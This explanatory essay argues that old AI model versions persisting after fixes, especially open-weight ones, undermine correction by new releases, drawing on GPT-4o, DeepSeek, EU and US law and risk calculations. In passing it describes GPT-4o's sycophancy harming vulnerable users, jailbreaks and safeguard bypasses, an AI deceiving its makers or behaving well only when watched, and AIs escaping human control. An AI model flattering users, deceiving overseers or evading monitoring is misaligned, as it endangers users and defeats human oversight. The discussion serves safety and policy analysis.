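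The Commission began by requesting information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had misused a public wiki, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

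The EU AI Act gives providers until August 2027 to meet its requirements for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as the original DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after that cut-off, so the extension does not cover that model.

The Act also exempts providers of models with public weights and a free and open licence from much of the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 93 has no exception for open models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards beforehand and on warning the companies that build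 on the model.

A government can quickly remove a closed model from use. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, officials worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, a problem that Anthropic considered narrow. The law firm knows of no earlier case in which the government used export controls against a particular frontier model.

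Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to a letter published by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored worldwide access.

The order was hard on customers, who had no notice and no say in it. Spencer Fane, another law firm, points out that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls without defining when it would do so. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to judicial review. Such a law would be a better basis for withdrawing a flawed model than export controls, which depend on who is using it.

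In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, though only the copies under their own control. The governor vetoed it. SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but gives the state no power to order a model's withdrawal.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models and focus on content. A company that finds its public service producing illegal content must stop the output and correct the model, for example by training it further, and regulators can suspend the service. Because Chinese law determines what counts as a fault, Perplexity's R1 1776, which answers questions censored in China, would be the faulty version there.

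### Liability for old versions

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI that a company runs on its own servers, and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

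Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective under the directive, but a company can be liable if it fails to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe and the update was within its control. A developer hosting an old model with a known, dangerous fault can be liable this way, since it can patch the model, send requests to another one or retire it. A developer that has published corrected weights can argue that it cannot install them on other people's computers.

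The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A business that builds such a model into a product it sells can still be liable for the product, so it has a reason to look for a corrected version even if the original developer never contacts it. People harmed by GPT-4o as it was in 2025 cannot claim under the directive, because it does not cover products already on the market.

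### What an order can do about downloaded copies

If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of an open-weight model, the provider could delete its download page, stop offering the model through its own services and tell the customers it knows about. It could not disable copies held by others, for the same reasons that Microsoft and Runway could not. Article 93 is also addressed to providers, not to people who have uploaded mirrors or businesses that have already downloaded the file.

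Other authorities could reach some of those people. National regulators can order companies in the EU to withdraw AI systems that present a risk, and they can identify the seller of a product sold there. Regulators would first have to discover which products contained the model, perhaps under another name, and acting on one product at a time would be slow. Their orders would mostly not reach private copies or foreign hosts.

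An order could at least give people the explanation that holders of Mage-Flow lacked. If a regulator published what was wrong with a model, a company's lawyers would find it hard to justify keeping it.

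## How far persistence weakens the case for correction by new versions

The argument for correcting AI by releasing new versions depends on four premises:

1. People notice a released model's faults.
2. The developer can fix them.
3. The fixed version replaces the faulty one.
4. The harm done in the meantime is bearable.

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is mostly that use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. It has much less to do with replacing faulty versions, which a company can count on only while it runs every copy and is willing to switch the old version off.

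The case for correction by new versions assumes that the fixed version replaces the faulty one, which is not true while people keep using the faulty one. The harm done in the meantime is also harder to bear, because it continues until people stop using the old version, however early the developer releases a fix. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 190 days after GPT-5 came out, and people may never stop using a model with open weights. But people can still notice faults and developers can still fix them while an old version stays in use. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic when subscribers asked for GPT-4o back.

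The harm that persistence adds depends on how many people keep the old version, how long they keep it, and whether the harm grows with use or could come from a single misuse.

### Harm that grows with use

Flattery and bad medical advice do harm roughly in proportion to how much people use the model. A simple measure of use is the user-day, which is one person using the faulty version for one day. The figures in this example are invented.

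Suppose a faulty update reaches 50 million daily users for four days before the developer rolls it back, for a total of 200 million user-days. Now suppose another developer releases a fixed version and most people switch, but N people a day keep using the old one at first, and that number halves every h days. Their use adds up to N × h / ln 2 user-days, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table gives this total, and also what it would be if the developer ended access after 190 days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

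| Daily users at first | Number halves every | User-days, no end date | User-days, access ends after 190 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 180 days | 26 million | 13 million |
| 100,000 | 365 days | 53 million | 16 million |
| 1 million | 180 days | 260 million | 135 million |
| 1 million | 365 days | 527 million | 160 million |

The smallest remnant adds about an eighth as many user-days as the four-day fault. The largest adds more than two and a half times as many, and passes the four-day fault's total after about eight months. With an end date, even the largest remnant stays below that total. The developer of a closed model can set an end date, but nobody can set one for weights that other people hold.

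The example makes three doubtful assumptions: every user-day does the same harm, nobody new starts using the old version, and the new version removes the fault completely. People who stay with a flattering model may be the ones it affects most, in which case their continued use does more harm than the example estimates. New users do start using old open-weight models. On the other hand, GPT-5 reduced GPT-4o's faults without removing them, so moving everyone to it would have prevented only part of the harm.

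GPT-4o's history also shows how much harm can happen before a fixed version exists. From the end of the rollback on 29 April 2025 until GPT-5 came out 100 days later, ChatGPT's default model had a milder form of the sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so at least 71 million people used it on an average day, or at least 7 billion user-days over the whole period. If 300,000 people a day then chose GPT-4o for the 190 days it remained available, they added 57 million user-days, less than 1% as many. Even ten times as many people would have added only about 8%. If the lawsuits are right about the model, its persistence did real harm, but OpenAI's delay in fixing the fault exposed far more people to it.

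No such comparison is possible for DeepSeek-R1 or Stable Diffusion 1.5, because nobody knows how many people run them each day.

### When one misuse is enough

Other harms don't grow steadily with use. If one person uses a model to make a biological weapon, everyone else's sensible behavior doesn't undo the damage.

Suppose each holder of a model's weights has a one-in-a-million chance of ever causing such a disaster with it. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each holder's chance and n is the number of holders. This is about 10% with 100,000 holders and about 63% with 1 million.

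The calculation assumes that all holders have the same chance of causing a disaster, that they act independently, and that anyone who causes one could not have done it without this particular model. The first assumption strongly affects how much it would help to reduce the number of copies. Suppose that 999,990 of the million holders would never do harm and that the other ten each have a 10% chance. The average is still one in a million, and the probability of a disaster is 65%, much the same as before. If pressure on hosts makes 900,000 holders give up their copies, the probability falls to about 10% when everyone has the same chance. It stays at 65% if the ten dangerous people keep theirs, as they probably would.

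*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of holders, but a popular model could well have hundreds of thousands. Its developer cannot rely on safety tools published with the weights to lower the risk from each holder, because anyone running the model can easily switch the tools off.

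Releasing a better version does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse, because people who would misuse the old model have no reason to upgrade. The developer therefore has to decide before publishing the weights whether the potential harm is acceptable, considering everyone who might ever obtain them. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss by training the model as an attacker would.

### The developer keeps the lesson

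A defender of correction by new versions can reply that the developer learns from a faulty model even if old copies survive. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI learned to test for sycophancy before release. This benefited the hundreds of millions of people who used GPT-5, far more than stayed with GPT-4o.

Persistence does not prevent progress, because each release can be better than the last while millions of people go on using earlier ones. But the promise that new versions correct AI's faults can mean either that the newest model is better or that the models people use are better. What a developer learns from a flawed model guarantees only the first, which does not reassure the parents of a teenager who still talks to an old model.

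Developers do not always learn from flaws in earlier versions. A jailbreak that people had shared for DeepSeek's V3.2 worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Other companies can learn from a developer's mistake only if somebody publishes the lesson, as OpenAI did after the April update.

### Most users move on

The evidence mostly supports this objection for hosted models. By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day, and Meta's models dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most used open models within months.

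Experimental evidence is more mixed on whether people want to leave a flattering model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants found GPT-5.2 slightly more useful and more enjoyable than GPT-4o, and chose it 5.6 percentage points more often. When the researchers made a chatbot more sycophantic, participants liked it no better and, if anything, liked it less. The researchers concluded that companies may already have matched their models to the amount of flattery users want.

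In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

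The two results are compatible. People may like a flattering chatbot better than a blunt one and still not want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already give them. The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 is closer to the choice ChatGPT's users faced, and it suggests most will accept a good successor. But GPT-5.2 led by 5.6 points, which means many people still preferred GPT-4o, and neither experiment included anyone giving up a companion after a year of conversations.

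Moving most users to a corrected version also does less good than the share moved suggests if those who remain are in more danger. If they are ten times as likely as the average user to be in a crisis, 100,000 of them will include as many people in crisis as a million average users. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-4o's last users had conversations while in crisis.

The objection that most people move to the corrected version is weaker for open-weight models. Download figures for DeepSeek's R1 do not indicate that most people replaced the original with its update. Where a single misuse is enough to cause serious harm, it hardly matters whether most people have switched.

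### Better defences and newer rivals

An old model may also matter less with time because security teams fix the software weaknesses it could exploit and attackers get better models elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If so, an attacker who loses access to an old open model can soon replace it with one at least as capable.

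An old model adds less harm if newer weights are equally dangerous, but in that case the developers have not corrected anything. The declining importance of old weights is reassuring only if defences improve faster than attackers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends strengthening critical infrastructure and institutions' ability to respond to new threats, because some safeguards on models will fail. Özcan and colleagues want societies to do this now, while the threats are still comparatively limited, and to govern the models as well.

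*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses an economic model to determine when a developer should release weights. In the model, controlled access is best when misuse would be severe and attackers would be slow to find a substitute. Release with safeguards is best when misuse is moderate, and the case for it grows as attackers find substitutes faster. The case for release also depends on defenders turning their access into protection quickly enough to keep up.

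The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of the combinations tested within a narrow range of plausible values. Within a wide range it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. Settling the matter therefore requires knowing how fast each side learns to use open models, not just that defenders benefit from them too.

Better defences against attackers do not reduce the harm from everyday faults. A more secure power grid, for example, does not help a user whom GPT-4o flatters into quitting their medication. The relevant defence would be a router that sends dangerous conversations elsewhere, and GPT-4o had one only in ChatGPT. An old chatbot running in a companion app remains as bad at recognising a crisis as it was when it launched.

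### Faults that outsiders find

Supporters of open release argue that people find faults sooner in a published model because more of them can examine it. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models support this, and Perplexity's version of R1 is evidence that outsiders can also fix faults.

But outsiders can find faults in closed models too, as GPT-4o's users and Keeman and Keeman did. Open weights mainly add the chance to repair those faults, but they also make the faulty version harder to replace. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the fault. Outside repair is well suited to censorship, because users who want uncensored answers will look for the repaired version, but poorly suited to a model's ability to help make a weapon, because people who want that ability will ignore the repair.

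Better tools could reduce the drawbacks of this trade-off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for inferring which original a modified model descends from, and watermarks that remain in the weights after they are altered. With these, a company could find out that a product it bought contains an old DeepSeek model under another name. Somebody would still have to check, and then persuade whoever runs the model to change it.

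### The comparison with natural selection

Several researchers compare AI development to evolution by natural selection. Organisms differ, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of descendants, so the traits of those that leave more descendants become more common. In the comparison, successive AI models take the place of generations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) includes a table that matches a generation to one cycle of improving a model, and offspring to the model's modified copies.

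*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the comparison with evolution more exact. The organism is a whole trained model with its weights fixed, and the population is all existing models and their variants. Models inherit much of their structure from their parents, for example through weights or training data. They also vary, and those that do well in use are more likely to be kept, copied and built on, so the population meets the usual requirements for selection.

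A corrected version can eliminate a fault only if people stop copying and using the flawed one, and the developer is not the only one who decides that. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists developers, consumers and regulators as the groups whose choices affect which models survive. GPT-4o's subscribers had a say in whether it stayed available because OpenAI listened to them, but people who had copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 put it back online without needing anyone's agreement.

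Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses the comparison to make a much more pessimistic prediction. He expects competing companies to copy whichever AIs seem most successful, including some that succeed by harmful means nobody has detected, and the resulting population is likely to be dangerous. Sycophancy is a milder fault that could spread this way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that it may become an enduring trait of AI companions, because companies profit when users keep talking.

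The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks has picked the wrong comparison. They think AI development so far is closer to domestication, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that when AI companies find deceptive behaviour in a model, they train against it in later releases, which he calls "domestication working as advertised".

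Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find this less reassuring than Boudry does. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens in an open environment. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they object that open weights are easy to copy and modify, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that breeding doesn't require a central plan, since medieval farmers produced their crops without one, and that a variety of tastes makes it less likely that everyone will end up with the same dangerous kind of AI.

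Boudry's reply is reasonable on whether AIs will evolve a drive for power, but it doesn't make the persistence of flawed versions less worrying. If many developers act as breeders, one of them can keep a line of models going after all the others have given it up. His evidence that companies select against faults in later releases concerns the newest models and doesn't show that the old ones go out of use.

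In a second exchange, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because developers judge a complex AI mostly by what it does in tests and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. This doubt about noticing faults has some support, since OpenAI's method of simulating a release cannot measure very rare behaviour.

Müller and colleagues expect imperfect control of evolving AIs to favour those that escape it, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. Something similar happens when a developer withdraws a model, although here people, rather than the model itself, keep copies from being removed. The copies most likely to survive a search are renamed ones, such as OctoAI's version of WizardLM-2, along with compressed files and copies on foreign sites.

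The comparison with evolution is also inexact in other ways. People modify models for a purpose, while natural mutations have no aim. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that two models adapted from the same parent tend to be more alike than a parent and its child, because the changes are fast and go in the same direction. An old model can also survive without descendants, because a file does not age. And a company can bring back a retired model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas an extinct species stays extinct. These last two differences make old versions harder to eliminate than the comparison implies.

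The need for computing power makes it harder for old versions to stay in use. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that people will decide, at least at first, which AI systems get computing power. Someone has to pay to run an old model, and large ones are expensive, so small models that fit on a laptop have the best chance of lasting.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* criticises the comparison between evolution and the training of a single AI, which some people use to predict sudden jumps in ability. Its objections do not count against treating whole models as generations.

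### Wentworth's argument and a reply

Persistence is a problem for correction even when developers notice faults and know how to fix them. An older argument holds that in the most dangerous cases they will not get that far. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that if this process is enough to make AI safe, humanity probably survives, because people will fix the problems they can see. He argues that AI kills everyone mostly in worlds where the process fails, so people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on those worlds.

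Correction by new versions could fail because AI suddenly becomes so much more capable that there is no second try, or because an AI behaves well only to deceive its makers. Wentworth is more interested in simpler failures. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers learn to suppress the messages, and customers get worse software with fewer visible errors. Wentworth thinks training AI on human feedback has the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, which fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see.

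People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of his examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The evidence may also come too late. Leaded petrol made engines run better while it slowly poisoned people, and no short laboratory test would have revealed the harm.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits the story of the executive well, because OpenAI relied on users' approval to train and test the model. But users noticed the flattery and were mocking it within days. The failures that lawyers and clinicians later examined were less visible because they happened in private conversations, often with people in no state to complain.

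Wentworth's list does not include persistence, and persistence casts doubt on the optimistic half of his argument. Suppose the developer of an open-weight model discovers that it can help novices make a pathogen, and removes that ability from the next version. The process has worked, because the engineers saw the problem and fixed it, but the old weights are still on many computers. Seeing and fixing problems is enough for survival only if people can also get rid of the flawed designs.

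A good reply to Wentworth is that he divides the possibilities too sharply, since trial and error rarely works or fails completely. A round of training on human feedback may remove six faults and hide two. Developers need to remove enough faults before AI becomes too dangerous for mistakes. On this view, a partly effective process is worth having and improving, and researchers can learn from small failures.

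In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, published in October 2025, Max Harms imagines an AI of roughly human ability that its makers have trained, imperfectly, to accept correction. A cautious team monitors its written reasoning, examines its internal workings and sets traps to see whether it misbehaves when it appears to be unobserved. Each test the AI passes is some evidence that it is safe, but no single test proves it. Harms guesses at a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the plan, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about what the team is aiming at. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms would not recommend a plan with those odds, and disputes only Wentworth's certainty that it would fail.

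Wentworth answers that people who replace something hard to measure with something easy usually end up measuring nothing close to what they wanted. He accepts that some fields avoid this, for example where the market provides feedback and enough customers can recognise a problem.

That exception covers many of the faults that developers correct today. A programmer can tell when code does not run, and will complain or switch to a competitor. The exception covers flattery much less well, because the people who chose the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment thought it understood them. OpenAI needed clinicians to measure how badly its models handled a crisis. If somebody asks them, outside experts can partly replace customers who cannot see the problem, so Wentworth's objection is a reason to test more widely rather than to give up on testing.

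Persistence is a harder problem for the idea that partial success is good enough, because that idea assumes that each round leaves less danger than the one before. In a hypothetical example, a developer releases one open-weight model a year. The first has a 4% chance of causing a disaster in any year that it is in circulation, and each later model has half the chance of its predecessor, so the fourth has 0.5%. The risk in the fourth year would be 0.5% if each version replaced the last, but it is about 7% if all four stay in circulation and their risks are independent. That is almost double the risk in the first year, even though the newest model is only an eighth as likely to cause a disaster as the first.

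The risks would not be independent, because an attacker with four models to choose from would probably pick the most useful one instead of trying each in turn. In that case the yearly risk would stay at about 4%, no matter how safe the later versions became.
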